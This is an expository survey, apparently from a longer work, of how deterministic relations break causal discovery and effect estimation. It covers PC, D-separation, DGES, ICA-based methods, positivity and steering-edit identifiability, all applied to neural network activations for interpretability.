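The inventors of the PC algorithm described its problems with deterministic data two years after they published it, as Glymour, Ramsey and Wang note in *How PC Can Discover “Constitution”*. Researchers have since proposed several fixes, most of which suit tables with a few derived columns, such as body mass index (BMI) next to the height and weight that determine it. Nearly every column in a table of activations is derived, so most of the fixes lose their guarantee, their advantage, or both. The main exception is ordinary regression, which works better without noise.

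### Predicting the extra independences

Geiger, Verma and Pearl published an extension of d-separation for deterministic systems in 1990. It goes by the confusing name of D-separation, with a capital D. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) describes it as d-separation with one additional step:

1. Start with the set of variables held fixed.
2. Add every noise-free variable whose direct causes are all in the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.
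3. Check the paths as usual, treating everything in the enlarged set as fixed.

In the coin example, holding $A$ and $B$ fixed adds $H$ to the set. The definition in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) allows an endpoint to block its own path, so $H$ and $O$ are D-separated given $A$ and $B$. The rule therefore predicts the independence that made PC delete a true edge.

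This suggests replacing faithfulness with a weaker assumption, that every independence in the data comes either from the graph or from determinism. Li and colleagues adopt a version of it, which they call non-deterministic faithfulness. But D-separation derives independences from a known graph, while discovery has to infer the graph from the independences. Mabrouk and colleagues point out that using D-separation in place of d-separation doesn't make the graph easier to learn. In a network, the second step of D-separation adds every unit to the conditioning set once the input is in it, which confirms that we can't learn anything about the wiring from tests that hold the input fixed.

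D-separation also misses some independences, because it depends only on the graph and not on the particular functions. In the small network described earlier, $H_2$ is 0 when $H_1$ is 0 or 1, and 1 when $H_1$ is 2. Holding $H_1$ fixed therefore makes $H_2$ constant and so independent of the output. D-separation does not predict this, since no arrow runs from $H_1$ to $H_2$. The network also violates Li's assumption, because its output is independent of each input individually when nothing is held fixed, and determinism does not explain that.

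In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem lies in using a graph, because when some variables are functions of others, there is generally no graph that satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness. Their example is a set of numbers, the mean of those numbers, and a noisy copy of the mean. The noisy copy is independent of the numbers given the mean, and independent of the mean given the numbers, but no graph can imply both while keeping the noisy copy connected to the other variables. They say that D-separation does not cover this case, though the version that counts endpoints seems to. Their alternative represents every variable as a function of independent background factors, and they mention neural network interpretability as a possible application.

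### Skipping the misleading tests

The simplest fix is to drop determined variables before running PC. Glymour, Ramsey and Wang say that simple programming can exclude a variable that is, by definition, a known function of others. This is sensible for BMI, which is calculated from height and weight, but in a network it would remove every hidden unit, since each is a function of the inputs, and leave a graph of only the inputs.

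A more promising idea is to keep the variables and ignore the tests that determinism spoils. Mabrouk and colleagues detect these tests with the conditional entropy,

$$H(X \mid Z) = -\sum_{x,z} P(x,z) \log P(x \mid z),$$

which is zero exactly when $Z$ fixes $X$. If either variable under test has zero conditional entropy given the variables held fixed, their algorithm does not use the test to delete the edge. In the coin example it would skip the test of $H$ against $O$ given $A$ and $B$, and all four true edges would survive. The causal discovery program Tetrad offers a similar variant of PC. According to the Tetrad manual's *PCD* page, it works with any independence test and accepts prior knowledge about the order of the variables, but the determinism has to be detectable.

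Skipping a test can also leave a false edge in the graph. Mabrouk and colleagues give the example of a diamond graph in which $X$ affects $Y$ and $Z$, which together determine $T$. There is no direct arrow from $X$ to $T$, which can be established by testing whether $X$ and $T$ are independent given $Y$ and $Z$. But $Y$ and $Z$ determine $T$, so an algorithm that skips such tests keeps the edge between $X$ and $T$.

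Dense networks contain many diamonds. To show that an input affects a second-layer unit only through the first layer, PC must condition on the whole first layer, which determines the second-layer unit. To show that two units in the same layer don't affect each other, it must condition on their shared inputs, which determine both units. This variant skips these tests, which are the ones that could remove false edges. It would therefore keep nearly all the edges in a dense network, whereas plain PC deletes too many.

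Mabrouk and colleagues add rules to remove the false edges. One rule deletes the edge between two determined variables if neither belongs to the set that determines the other. It relies on the assumption that whenever a set of variables determines $X$, all of them are direct causes of $X$. That assumption fails in a network, because the inputs determine units many layers away. Suppose there are ten inputs and a thousand units in each hidden layer. The algorithm looks for small determining sets first, so it may well select the ten inputs as the determining set for every hidden unit, and then delete every edge between consecutive hidden layers.

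The reported results are good for the kind of data the method was meant for. On 750 datasets from random graphs of 10 to 50 discrete variables, it recovered about 15% more of the true edges than one earlier method for deterministic data and about 25% more than another. Those graphs had only 1 to 15 determined variables, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a graph where only the inputs are undetermined.

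### Searching for the sparsest graph

Score-based methods can avoid misleading tests if they search exhaustively. Exact search finds the best-scoring graph among all graphs, whereas Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) only improves its current graph step by step. With unlimited data, a graph that rules out a dependence in the table fits worse than one that allows it. Among the graphs that satisfy the Markov condition, the score's penalty then favours the one with the fewest edges.

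Li and colleagues prove that, under some mild technical conditions, exact search finds the true graph's equivalence class in the limit of large samples if and only if the **sparsest Markov representation** assumption holds. This assumption requires that the true class has fewer edges than any other class that satisfies the Markov condition. It is strictly weaker than faithfulness.

The coin example violates faithfulness but meets the new assumption. The true graph has four edges. The graph that PC returned has three, but it implies that $H$ is independent of $O$, which contradicts the data. A graph with arrows to $O$ directly from $A$ and $B$ would satisfy the Markov condition but needs five edges. No other Markov equivalence class satisfies it with four or fewer edges, so exact search would recover the right graph.

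It fails on something even simpler. Let $A$ be a variable that takes at least two values, let $H = A$, and let $O = H$. The following two graphs have the same number of arrows:

| Graph | Arrows | Independence it implies | Effect of setting $H$ on $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A \rightarrow H \rightarrow O$ (true) | 2 | $A$ and $O$, given $H$ | $O$ follows $H$ |
| $H \leftarrow A \rightarrow O$ | 2 | $H$ and $O$, given $A$ | None |

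Both implied independences hold, because fixing any one of the variables fixes the other two. A graph with a single arrow can't work, because it would leave one variable unconnected and all three depend on one another. So the two graphs tie for sparsest, and they belong to different equivalence classes because they join different pairs of variables. The same tie occurs when the variables are any one-to-one functions of one another, not just copies.

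The order of the layers does not distinguish the two graphs, because every arrow in both runs from an earlier layer to a later one. Assuming that no connections skip a layer would rule out the second graph. That assumption is reasonable for a plain feedforward network, but a transformer's residual stream gives each layer a direct route to every later one.

The sparsest graph can also be wrong. Suppose that $H_1 = A + B$, $H_2 = A - B$ and $O = H_1 + H_2$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent. The true graph has six arrows. But $O$ always equals $2A$, so replacing its two incoming arrows with one from $A$ gives a graph with five. Exact search would rank this graph above the true one, however much data it had. The problem gets worse as layers get wider than the input. With ten inputs and a thousand units per layer, a second-layer unit has a thousand incoming arrows in the true graph, but would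 need only ten if they came straight from the inputs. The true graph of a dense trained network has about as many arrows as the architecture permits, so there is little reason to expect the sparsity assumption to hold.

The amount of computation is also a problem. There are 29,281 possible graphs of five variables and about $4 \times 10^{18}$ of ten. Some algorithms avoid scoring them one at a time, but Li and colleagues still ran their exact method on at most 16 variables. The layer order helps because it lets the search choose each unit's causes separately, but a unit with a thousand possible causes still has $2^{1000}$ possible sets of them.

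### What DGES does, and what it would save

Li and colleagues designed DGES (Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search) to get the benefits of exact search at a lower cost. It has three phases.

1. **Find the deterministic clusters.** DGES regresses each variable on all the others and counts it as deterministic if almost nothing is left over (in the experiments, a residual measure below 0.001). It then tries subsets of these variables in order of size to find the minimal clusters, such as height, weight and BMI.
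2. **Run a modified greedy search over everything.** When a variable's proposed causes determine either end of an edge, the search ignores the apparent independence and keeps the edge. The resulting graph satisfies the Markov condition but has too many edges.
3. **Run exact search on the clusters and their neighbours only.** If the true graph is the sparsest, this removes the redundant edges.

DGES does not promise to find the arrows inside a cluster. Its guarantee covers the edges among the noisy variables and the edges between clusters and noisy variables, up to the usual equivalence class. It needs the Markov condition, non-deterministic faithfulness, the sparsest-graph assumption, and one more condition: a noisy variable with $p$ direct causes in a minimal cluster of $c$ variables must satisfy

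$$p < c - 1.$$

For example, suppose a cluster has $V_3 = V_1 + V_2$. If a noisy variable $V_4$ depends only on $V_3$, replacing $V_3$ requires both $V_1$ and $V_2$, so the true graph is sparser. If $V_4$ depends on $V_2$ and $V_3$, we can replace that pair with $V_1$ and $V_2$, or with $V_1$ and $V_3$, so three graphs are equally sparse. For a one-to-one pair, $c$ is 2 and the condition allows no causes from the cluster.

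In simulations, DGES and full exact search generally did better than GES and a version of PC that drops near-duplicates from the variables held fixed. DGES's running time grew much more slowly than exact search's. The tests used 8 to 16 variables for linear models and 6 to 10 for nonlinear ones, with one or two clusters in each graph and ten random runs per setting. The scores covered only the edges between clusters and noisy variables, which are the edges the guarantee applies to.

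On real data, DGES was better at finding clusters than at finding the arrows inside them. In a table of 32 variables from clinical trials, it correctly grouped height, weight and BMI, as well as two sets of drug measurements that obey exact formulas. But it drew an arrow from weight to BMI and none from height to BMI, although BMI is calculated from both.

The census data from the previous section show a similar pattern. DGES connected the two income variables to age, sex and occupation, which PC did not. But it drew the arrow from adjusted income to income, which is backwards, because the census computes adjusted income from income. The two incomes are also a one-to-one pair, so the guarantee doesn't cover any effects they have on other variables. The DGES graph is more believable than PC's, but the theory doesn't explain why it should be right.

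If the data include a network's inputs and all its units, every hidden unit belongs to a deterministic cluster, and so does every input that feeds a hidden unit. The third phase of DGES is then an exact search over the whole network, which is the computation DGES was meant to avoid. The first phase adds more work. With 100 units that each depend on five others, checking all the sets of five takes about seven billion regressions. DGES's guarantee also covers no edges, because there are no noisy variables left.

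DGES is more useful if most of the recorded variables have noise and only a few are exact sums, such as the residual stream before and after a layer. Leaving most units unrecorded would provide that noise, but it would also introduce the hidden common causes described in the previous section, which Li and colleagues assume do not exist.

### Linear models with separable sources

A method can identify the arrows inside a deterministic cluster if it adds assumptions about the functions. In *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) assume that every variable is a weighted sum of others plus a weighted sum of independent random sources. A variable needn't have its own source, so it can be an exact function of the rest.

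The method first separates the sources. If they are not Gaussian, independent component analysis (a standard technique for unmixing signals) can work out how much of each source every variable contains. Suppose that

$$x_1 = s_1, \qquad x_2 = s_2, \qquad x_3 = 2x_1 + 3x_2.$$

Unmixing shows that $x_3$ contains two parts of $s_1$ and three parts of $s_2$. Since $s_1$ appears in $x_1$ but not in $x_2$, the method attributes that part of $x_3$ to $x_1$ and recovers the weight 2. It recovers the weight 3 in the same way. Determinism doesn't prevent this method from recovering the weights, whereas PC would remove any edge from $x_3$ to a later variable once it held $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed.

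The recordings would look the same if $x_3$ took $s_1$ and $s_2$ directly and ignored $x_1$ and $x_2$. Yang and colleagues exclude this by requiring that no source used to identify a cause also reaches the effect by a separate route. They also require each effect to contain at least one source that its cause lacks, and any group of $k$ candidate causes to contain at least $k$ sources in total. Assuming separable sources and a version of faithfulness, they prove that these three conditions are sufficient to identify the structure, and that the conditions on routes and on groups of causes are also necessary.

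Even a purely linear network would usually violate the model's assumptions. In a dense first layer, every unit mixes all the inputs and so contains all the sources, as does every unit in the second layer. No second-layer unit has a source that its causes lack, so the model excludes every arrow between hidden layers. The counting condition would also fail in any network with more candidate causes than sources. Real networks are also nonlinear, and their inputs may not be mixtures of independent sources.

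In simulations with 5 to 10 recorded variables and uniformly distributed sources, Yang and colleagues recovered graphs with shared sources more accurately than four existing methods, even when some of their method's conditions failed. The results depended heavily on how well the unmixing step worked. The method might suit a sparse, nearly linear part of a network, but researchers would first have to find one.

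### The shape of a function as evidence

With two variables and no noise, independence tests cannot show which variable is the cause. If $Y = f(X)$ and $f$ is invertible, then $X$ is also a function of $Y$. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2010) proposes a method for identifying the cause in this case. The method assumes that the function and the distribution of the cause are set independently, so the function should be no steeper than average where values of the cause are most common.

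Suppose $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $Y = X^2$. The values of $Y$ pile up near 0, which is exactly where the inverse function $\sqrt{Y}$ is steepest. If $Y$ were the cause, this match would be a coincidence. The method rescales both variables to run from 0 to 1 and computes

$$C_{X \to Y} = \int_0^1 \log |f'(x)|\, p(x)\, dx,$$

where $p$ is the density of $X$. A negative value means that $X$ is the cause. In this example it is $\log 2 - 1 \approx -0.31$, so the answer is correct.

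The method picked the right direction for 78% of 51 real cause–effect pairs, and for 82% of 231 pairs of water-level gauges on the Rhine, where upstream levels affect downstream ones. In simulations with inputs concentrated near 0, it was right every time for $x^2$ and $x^3$, which are flat there, and wrong every time for the square root and cube root, which are steepest there. For more complicated random functions, it was right 85% to 100% of the time, because the peaks of the input distribution seldom lined up with all the steep parts of the function.

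Training adjusts a network's functions to its data, whereas no such process adjusts a river to the distribution of its water levels. A unit that spreads its outputs evenly over their range is steepest where its inputs are most common. Its output is then uniform while its input is not, so $C_{X \to Y}$ is positive and the method infers the wrong direction. It's not clear how many trained units look like this, but training can favor them, and the method can't detect them.

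Daniušis and colleagues also discuss a version for many variables related by an invertible matrix. It assumes that the directions in which the inputs vary have no special relation to the matrix. Under plain gradient descent, each update to a layer's weights is a sum of terms proportional to the layer's input vectors. Training therefore aligns the weights with the directions the inputs occupy, which contradicts the assumption.

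Even if the assumption held, the method would only find the direction of causation between $H$ and $O$, which the order of the layers already gives. Researchers usually want to know whether $H$ affects $O$ at all, or whether some earlier unit causes both. The method can't distinguish these cases because it assumes that one of the two variables causes the other.

### Regression without noise

If researchers know which units could feed a given unit, they can skip the independence tests and fit its equation directly. The lack of noise helps here. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $k$ inputs, $z = w_1 h_1 + \dots + w_k h_k$. Each run of the network gives one exact linear equation in the $k$ unknown weights, so $k$ runs with linearly independent inputs determine them all. With noise, the estimates would have errors that shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs.

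In the small network, the states $(H_1, H_2) = (1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$ give the outputs 1 and 0, so $w_1 = 1$ and $2w_1 + w_2 = 0$, which gives $w_2 = -2$. Two runs are enough to recover the true equation exactly, including the effect of $H_2$, even though $H_1$ determines $H_2$ in every run. Regression can separate their effects because $H_2$ is not a *linear* function of $H_1$.

The same approach works for one layer of a real network. A constant term adds one unknown, so it requires one more run. If the unit replaces negative sums with zero, as in the small network, its value is still an exact linear function of its inputs on the runs where it is positive, and $k + 1$ suitably varied runs of this kind are enough. For a layer with 768 inputs, that could mean fewer than a thousand runs, whereas PC might have to consider an enormous number of sets of variables to hold fixed.

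Regression does not need faithfulness or sparsity, but it has four other strong requirements. The order of computation must be known, as Yin and colleagues assume for CircuitLasso. The recording must include every direct input to the unit, the equation must have the right form, and the inputs must vary in all $k$ directions. A researcher who has the weights can easily meet the first three, but the regression then only recovers those weights. Regression would be more useful for learned features, whose equations nobody knows, but there the researcher has to guess the form of the equation, and the recording leaves out whatever the features fail to capture.

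The requirement that inputs vary in all directions can fail even for a single layer. GPT-2 subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates before each block processes it, so the 768 normalised coordinates always satisfy one exact linear relation and vary in at most 767 directions. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output on every possible input. When the inputs vary only slightly in some direction, the weights are identifiable in principle but sensitive to rounding. If the variation in one direction is 10,000 times smaller than in the main one, a relative rounding error of $10^{-7}$ can grow to about $10^{-3}$.

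The one-to-one chain that defeated exact search defeats regression as well. If $H = A$ and $O = H$, and the architecture allows $O$ to read both, then

$$O = wA + (1 - w)H$$

fits perfectly for every value of $w$. The true weight on $H$ is 1, but the recordings are equally compatible with 0, 5 or −3.

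## Can recordings show what a unit does when its inputs fix its value?

Suppose a researcher knows the causal graph and wants to estimate how much the output would change if a unit $h$ took a different value. Epidemiologists usually estimate a treatment's effect by comparing treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike. In a network without noise, runs that match on every input to $h$ also have the same value of $h$, so there is no comparison group.

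### The adjustment formula and what it needs

Let $x$ be the network's input, which affects the output $y$ through $h$ and also through other units. Comparing runs with high and low $h$ would mix the effect of $h$ with the effects of everything else that differs between those inputs. The adjustment formula separates them:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(h = a)] = \sum_x P(x)\, \mathbb{E}[y \mid h = a,\ x].$$

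For each input, we average the output over the runs that had that input and $h = a$, then weight each average by how often its input occurs. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) derives the formula for a medical exposure in three steps that also work here. We write $y^a$ for the output that a run would have with $h$ set to $a$.

1. $\mathbb{E}[y^a] = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}[y^a \mid x]$, because an overall average is a weighted average of group averages.
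2. $\mathbb{E}[y^a \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[y^a \mid h = a, x]$, provided that runs with the same input but different $h$ are otherwise comparable, and that some runs with that input do have $h = a$.
3. $\mathbb{E}[y^a \mid h = a, x] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid h = a, x]$, because in those runs $h$ really was $a$.

Positivity is what guarantees that the runs in step 2 exist:

$$P(h = a \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } P(x) > 0.$$

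For continuous variables the sum becomes an integral, as in *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025). Either way, if no run with input $x$ has $h = a$, then $\mathbb{E}[y \mid h = a, x]$ is undefined because there are no runs to average over.

Now let $h = f(x)$, as in a trained network. Then

$$P(h = a \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = f(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

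For each input, the recordings contain only the one value that $h$ takes on that input. A researcher who wants to know what would happen if $h$ were 0 on every input has data only for the inputs where it is already 0.

*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) points out that positivity concerns the joint distribution of the treatment and the variables held fixed, so it can fail even when every treatment value is common overall. It therefore isn't enough for $h$ to be often 0 and often positive across the whole dataset. Holding more variables fixed may remove more confounding, but it also makes positivity harder to satisfy. Holding a network's whole input fixed removes all the confounding, but also all the variation in $h$.

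Estimating the effect of a smaller change doesn't help either. A modified treatment policy shifts each person's treatment from what they received, for example by cutting everyone's exposure by a tenth. Estimating its effect still requires the new value to occur among people with the same background variables. For a unit with $h = f(x)$, each input $x$ allows only one value of $h$, so the only policy that meets this requirement is one that leaves $h$ unchanged.

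*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* uses the term "deterministic non-positivity" for a gap in the data that no larger sample could fill. An epidemiologist may be unsure whether a gap is of this kind, but an interpretability researcher can check by reading the unit's equation from the weights.

### When part of the input is enough

Sometimes holding only part of the input fixed is enough. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair coins, let $H$ be 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, and let $O = A + 2H$. Both coins determine $H$, but only $A$ also affects $O$ directly, so holding $A$ fixed removes the confounding. With $A$ fixed, $H$ still varies with $B$ and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so positivity holds. The adjustment formula gives an average $O$ of 2.5 for $H = 1$ and 0.5 for $H = 0$, and the difference of 2 is the correct effect.

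This worked because $B$ reaches the output only through $H$. It also depended on how $H$ combines $A$ and $B$. If $H$ were $A$ AND $B$, then $A = 0$ would force $H$ to 0, and positivity would fail for half the runs.

In a dense network, almost every part of the input reaches the output through hundreds of other units, so a variable like $B$ seldom exists. In a plain feedforward network, the researcher could hold the other units in $h$'s layer fixed instead of the input, because the input reaches the output only through that layer. But $h$ would then have to vary while those units stay the same. Continuous activations almost never repeat exactly, so the researcher would have to treat similar activations as equal.

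### Two networks with the same recordings

Suppose two networks each have an input $x$ and a unit $h = \max(0, x)$. In network 1, the output $y$ is a copy of $h$. In network 2, $h$ has no effect on $y$, which is a copy of a second unit that also computes $\max(0, x)$ from the input. A researcher records $x$, $h$ and $y$.

| $x$ | $h$ | $y$ as recorded, both networks | $y$ under $do(h=0)$, network 1 | $y$ under $do(h=0)$, network 2 |
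|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two networks produce identical recordings, and $h$ predicts $y$ perfectly in both. But when $h$ is set to 0 at $x = 2$, network 1 outputs 0 and network 2 outputs 2. If the four inputs are equally common, the intervention lowers network 1's average output from 0.75 to 0 and doesn't change network 2's.

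As with the one-to-one chain in the previous section, any weighted mix of the two candidates also fits the recordings, so the output at $x = 2$ under $do(h = 0)$ could be any number. Networks 1 and 2 also fit the same given graph, in which $x$ affects $h$ and both $x$ and $h$ may affect $y$, so knowing the graph doesn't distinguish them.

If the output has known limits, recordings can still narrow the answer to a range (partial identification). Suppose the output is a probability, $h$ is 0 on 99% of inputs, and the output averages 0.30 on those. They contribute 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.297 to the average under $do(h = 0)$, and the remaining 1% of inputs can add at most 0.01, so the average must lie between 0.297 and 0.307. That range is narrow but not very useful, because someone who switches off a rare feature usually wants to know what happens on the inputs where it was on, and there the average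 could be anything from 0 to 1.

Recordings do show the effect of one kind of intervention. If a researcher replaces a layer's entire state with its state on another input, and nothing bypasses the layer, the output will be the one already recorded for that input. But the recordings in this example can't show how much one part of a state contributes to the output.

### Determinism can hurt and help

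The two networks are examples of a more general problem. In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) study which causal effects can be determined from a known graph and observational data when the variables are discrete. They prove that hardly any are identifiable without some form of positivity. If a treatment $X$ has a directed path to an outcome that doesn't pass through another treatment, the effect is identifiable only if the assumptions guarantee that every value of $X$ has non-zero probability.

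The proof uses two models in which some treatment value $x^*$ never occurs. Let $Z$ be the next variable on the path from $X$ to the outcome. In the first model, $Z$ almost always equals a particular value $z^*$ when $X = x^*$, and rarely does otherwise. In the second, $Z$ does not depend on $X$ and rarely equals $z^*$. The models are identical whenever $X$ is not $x^*$, so they produce the same data, but they give different results under $do(X = x^*)$.

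This applies directly when researchers push a feature to several times its highest recorded value. It doesn't cover the two networks above, where $h = 0$ is common overall but has probability zero given $x = 2$. Chen and Darwiche show that for a graph like this one, with every variable recorded, positivity given the confounder is enough to make the adjustment formula valid.

The best-known tools for deciding whether an effect is identifiable are the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for rewriting interventional quantities as observational ones, and the ID algorithm, which takes a graph and returns either a formula or a failure. Researchers usually apply them under strict positivity, which requires every combination of values of the recorded variables to have non-zero probability. As Chen and Darwiche note, this condition fails whenever one recorded variable is a function of another. The ID algorithm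 is valid under weaker conditions, but it still requires every treatment value to occur at every setting of the treatment's direct causes, which is impossible for a deterministic unit. Given the graph of the two networks, it would return the adjustment formula, even though the two networks have different effects.

Determinism can also help. Chen and Darwiche's main result is that some effects become identifiable once we know that certain variables are functions of others, even if we don't know the functions. In their example, a country's legal driving age depends only on the country. Country and driving age both affect how fast people drive, and speed and driving age both affect accidents. Suppose the data include country, speed and accidents, but not driving age. Driving age is then a hidden common cause of speed and accidents, so the usual methods classify the effect of speed as unidentifiable.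 But driving age is constant within each country, so comparing faster and slower drivers in the same country removes the confounding.

In tests on random graphs, a fifth of the variables were hidden. With 50 variables, three quarters of them functional, the usual methods could not identify 15 of the 50 effects tested, and knowing which variables were functional made 11 of those identifiable. With 150 variables and the same share functional, the usual methods could identify none of the 50 effects, and this knowledge made only 5 identifiable.

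In the driving example, the hidden confounder is deterministic, but speed, the treatment, still varies within a country, so positivity can hold. Recording a neural network's input controls for every hidden unit in the same way, even if none of the units are recorded. This would deal with hidden common causes, but when the treatment is itself a hidden unit, the input fixes its value too, so positivity fails.

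The result is more useful for the tokens that a language model samples, because they have their own randomness. Holding the text so far fixed controls for all the hidden units that might influence both the next token and the final answer. The model also gives every token a non-zero probability, so positivity holds unless the sampling software excludes unlikely ones. A researcher could therefore estimate a token's effect on the model's answer from ordinary samples, although very unlikely tokens would require many samples.

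### Filling the gap with an assumption about shape

In a second paper, *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024), Chen and Darwiche treat any extra knowledge as a constraint that may make an effect identifiable by ruling out some models. For activations, an obvious constraint is the shape of the functions. If the output follows a simple enough curve, perhaps we can extend it from the inputs where $h$ is off to those where it is on.

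Social scientists have long worked with treatments that are exact functions of background variables. In a regression discontinuity design, for example, everyone who scores above a test cutoff might receive a scholarship and nobody below it would. No score has both scholarship holders and non-holders, just as no network input has two values of $h$. In *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) work out exactly when the average effect is still identifiable. Roughly, any two allowed outcome models that agree wherever there are data must also have the same overall average.

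Polynomials pass this test, because two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere. The researcher can fit one polynomial to the scholarship holders and another to everyone else, then extend both over the full range of scores. Cai and colleagues say that earlier results for the average effect needed much stronger assumptions of linearity.

This method gives a definite answer for the two networks, but the answer may be wrong. With $h$ off, we only see outputs for $x \le 0$, and they are all 0. If $x$ varies continuously, a polynomial that is 0 throughout an interval is 0 everywhere, so the method predicts that switching $h$ off at $x = 2$ gives an output of 0. This is right for network 1 but wrong for network 2, where the output would be 2. With $h$ off, network 2 outputs $\max(0, x)$, which has a kink at zero and so isn't a polynomial. The method can't detect the kink because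 it lies at the edge of the data for $h = 0$.

Many networks are built from units with kinks like this. A network whose units replace negative sums with zero computes a function made of linear pieces, and its behaviour on one piece need not determine its behaviour on the next. The polynomial assumption rules out functions with such kinks, which are the alternatives a researcher should worry about.

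Other common shortcuts have similar difficulties:

- If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, it is enough for treated and untreated people to overlap in part of the population, as *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) explains. But a unit that the variables held fixed determine has no overlap at any input.
- Economists often estimate the effect at a cutoff only, by comparing people just above it with people just below. This works if the treatment jumps there. The unit $\max(0, x)$ rises gradually from zero, so inputs just above and below the threshold give it almost the same value.

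### Edits in directions that the recordings never explore

Researchers commonly choose sparse autoencoder features by how well their activations predict some behaviour, then add or remove those features to change the behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ask whether the recordings used to choose the features can also predict the effect of these edits. They prove that, for a broad class of functions, the recordings can't predict it whenever the average edit moves the activations in a direction that the recordings don't contain.

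Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the vector of recorded activations and $F(\mathbf{h})$ the output that the rest of the network computes from it. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(\mathbf{h})$, which may differ between prompts. To first order, its average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(\mathbf{h})^\top \nabla F(\mathbf{h})\right],$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate. The proof replaces $F$ with another function that fits the recordings equally well.

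1. Take the differences between all the activation vectors that can occur, and let $V$ be the set of directions they span.
2. Choose a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and a recorded state $\mathbf{h}_1$, and define $F_\zeta(\mathbf{h}) = F(\mathbf{h}) + \zeta^\top(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}_1)$.
3. For any recorded state, $\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero. The two functions give the same outputs, and therefore the same correlations, rank tests, differences in means and probe coefficients.
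4. The gradient of $F_\zeta$ is larger than that of $F$ by $\zeta$ everywhere, so the average effect changes by $\bar{u}^\top \zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. If any part of $\bar{u}$ lies outside $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ makes the effect any number at all.

The same shift applies to the full effect of a large edit as well as to the first-order approximation. Guo and colleagues build on a 2020 argument by Christopher Anders and co-authors about the input gradients of image classifiers.

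An example with two prompts illustrates the proof. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, and the prompts give the states (1, 1) and (3, 1) with outputs 1 and 3. The function $F = p$ fits, but so does $F = p + t(q - 1)$ for every $t$, because $q$ is 1 in both recordings. Adding 0.5 to $q$ changes the output by $0.5t$, and the recordings don't determine $t$.

More data would fix this example if other prompts gave $q$ different values. Since $n$ prompts span at most $n - 1$ directions, 500 prompts miss at least 269 directions of a 768-dimensional vector, and adding prompts lowers that minimum. In the paper's evaluation, each group had at most eleven prompts, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions the group spanned. This is a good reason to distrust predictions from small groups of prompts, but it doesn't show that a larger sample would miss the same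 directions.

Some directions stay unexplored however many prompts we add. If every prompt starts with the same template, the activations on that template never vary. There is also one direction in which GPT-2's normalised coordinates can't vary. And if two units always have equal values, no recording shows what happens when only one of them changes. Guo and colleagues use an example in which two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, but editing that coordinate has no effect on the output.

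The theorem only covers states that lie in a flat subspace. In the two-network example, the recorded pairs $(x, h)$ include (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which span the plane, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them and the theorem doesn't apply. The effect of $h$ is still unidentifiable, because we can add a multiple of the nonlinear function $h - \max(0, x)$, which is zero on every recorded pair. Exploring every direction is therefore necessary but not sufficient for identifying the effects of arbitrary edits.

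### How much the class of functions matters

The proof also assumes that adding an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) to any candidate function gives another candidate, so if $F$ is a candidate, then so is $F_\zeta$ for every $\zeta$. Extra knowledge about the network helps only if it breaks this condition.

Limiting how sharply the function can bend does not rule out $F_\zeta$, because adding a linear term to $F$ doesn't change how sharply it bends. Assuming that the function is linear doesn't rule out $F_\zeta$ either, since the sum of two linear functions is linear. Linearity was enough to determine the function in the small network at the start, where $Y = H_1 - 2H_2$, but only because its three hidden states span both directions.

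A limit on steepness bounds the effect of an edit. If the output can change by at most 5 per unit of distance, an edit of length 0.1 can change it by at most 0.5 in either direction. But if the edit lies entirely outside the explored directions, the recordings may still not show whether the effect is positive or negative.

Smoothness is more useful when the states fill a region instead of lying on a surface or at scattered points. Then every small edit leads to a state that some other input produces, and the recorded outputs around a state determine the gradient there. This would require inputs that vary continuously in at least as many dimensions as the layer has. Text prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite list, so their activations are isolated points. Different smooth functions can match the recorded outputs at all of those points and still have different slopes there. Researchers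 who estimate slopes from text are therefore assuming that the function has no unexpected changes between the points.

Knowing the architecture should narrow the range further. Many transformers normalise the residual stream before computing the output, which bounds the output for any given weights. Adding a linear term would break this bound, because the term grows indefinitely. The set of functions that one transformer architecture can compute is therefore probably not closed in the way the theorem requires. Still, different weights can produce functions that behave much like $F_\zeta$ across realistic edits, so the uncertainty could remain large.

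The theorem is about what recordings alone can establish, but interpretability researchers usually have more than recordings. If they know the weights, there is no ambiguity about which function the unit computes, and they can compute that function's gradient with one backward pass per prompt.

### Structure in the data that the network doesn't use

Guo and colleagues are concerned with directions that the network might respond to but in which the data never vary. The data can also vary in ways that don't affect what the network does. In 2025, a group of interpretability researchers argued that methods for decomposing one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the data instead of the features that the model computes with.

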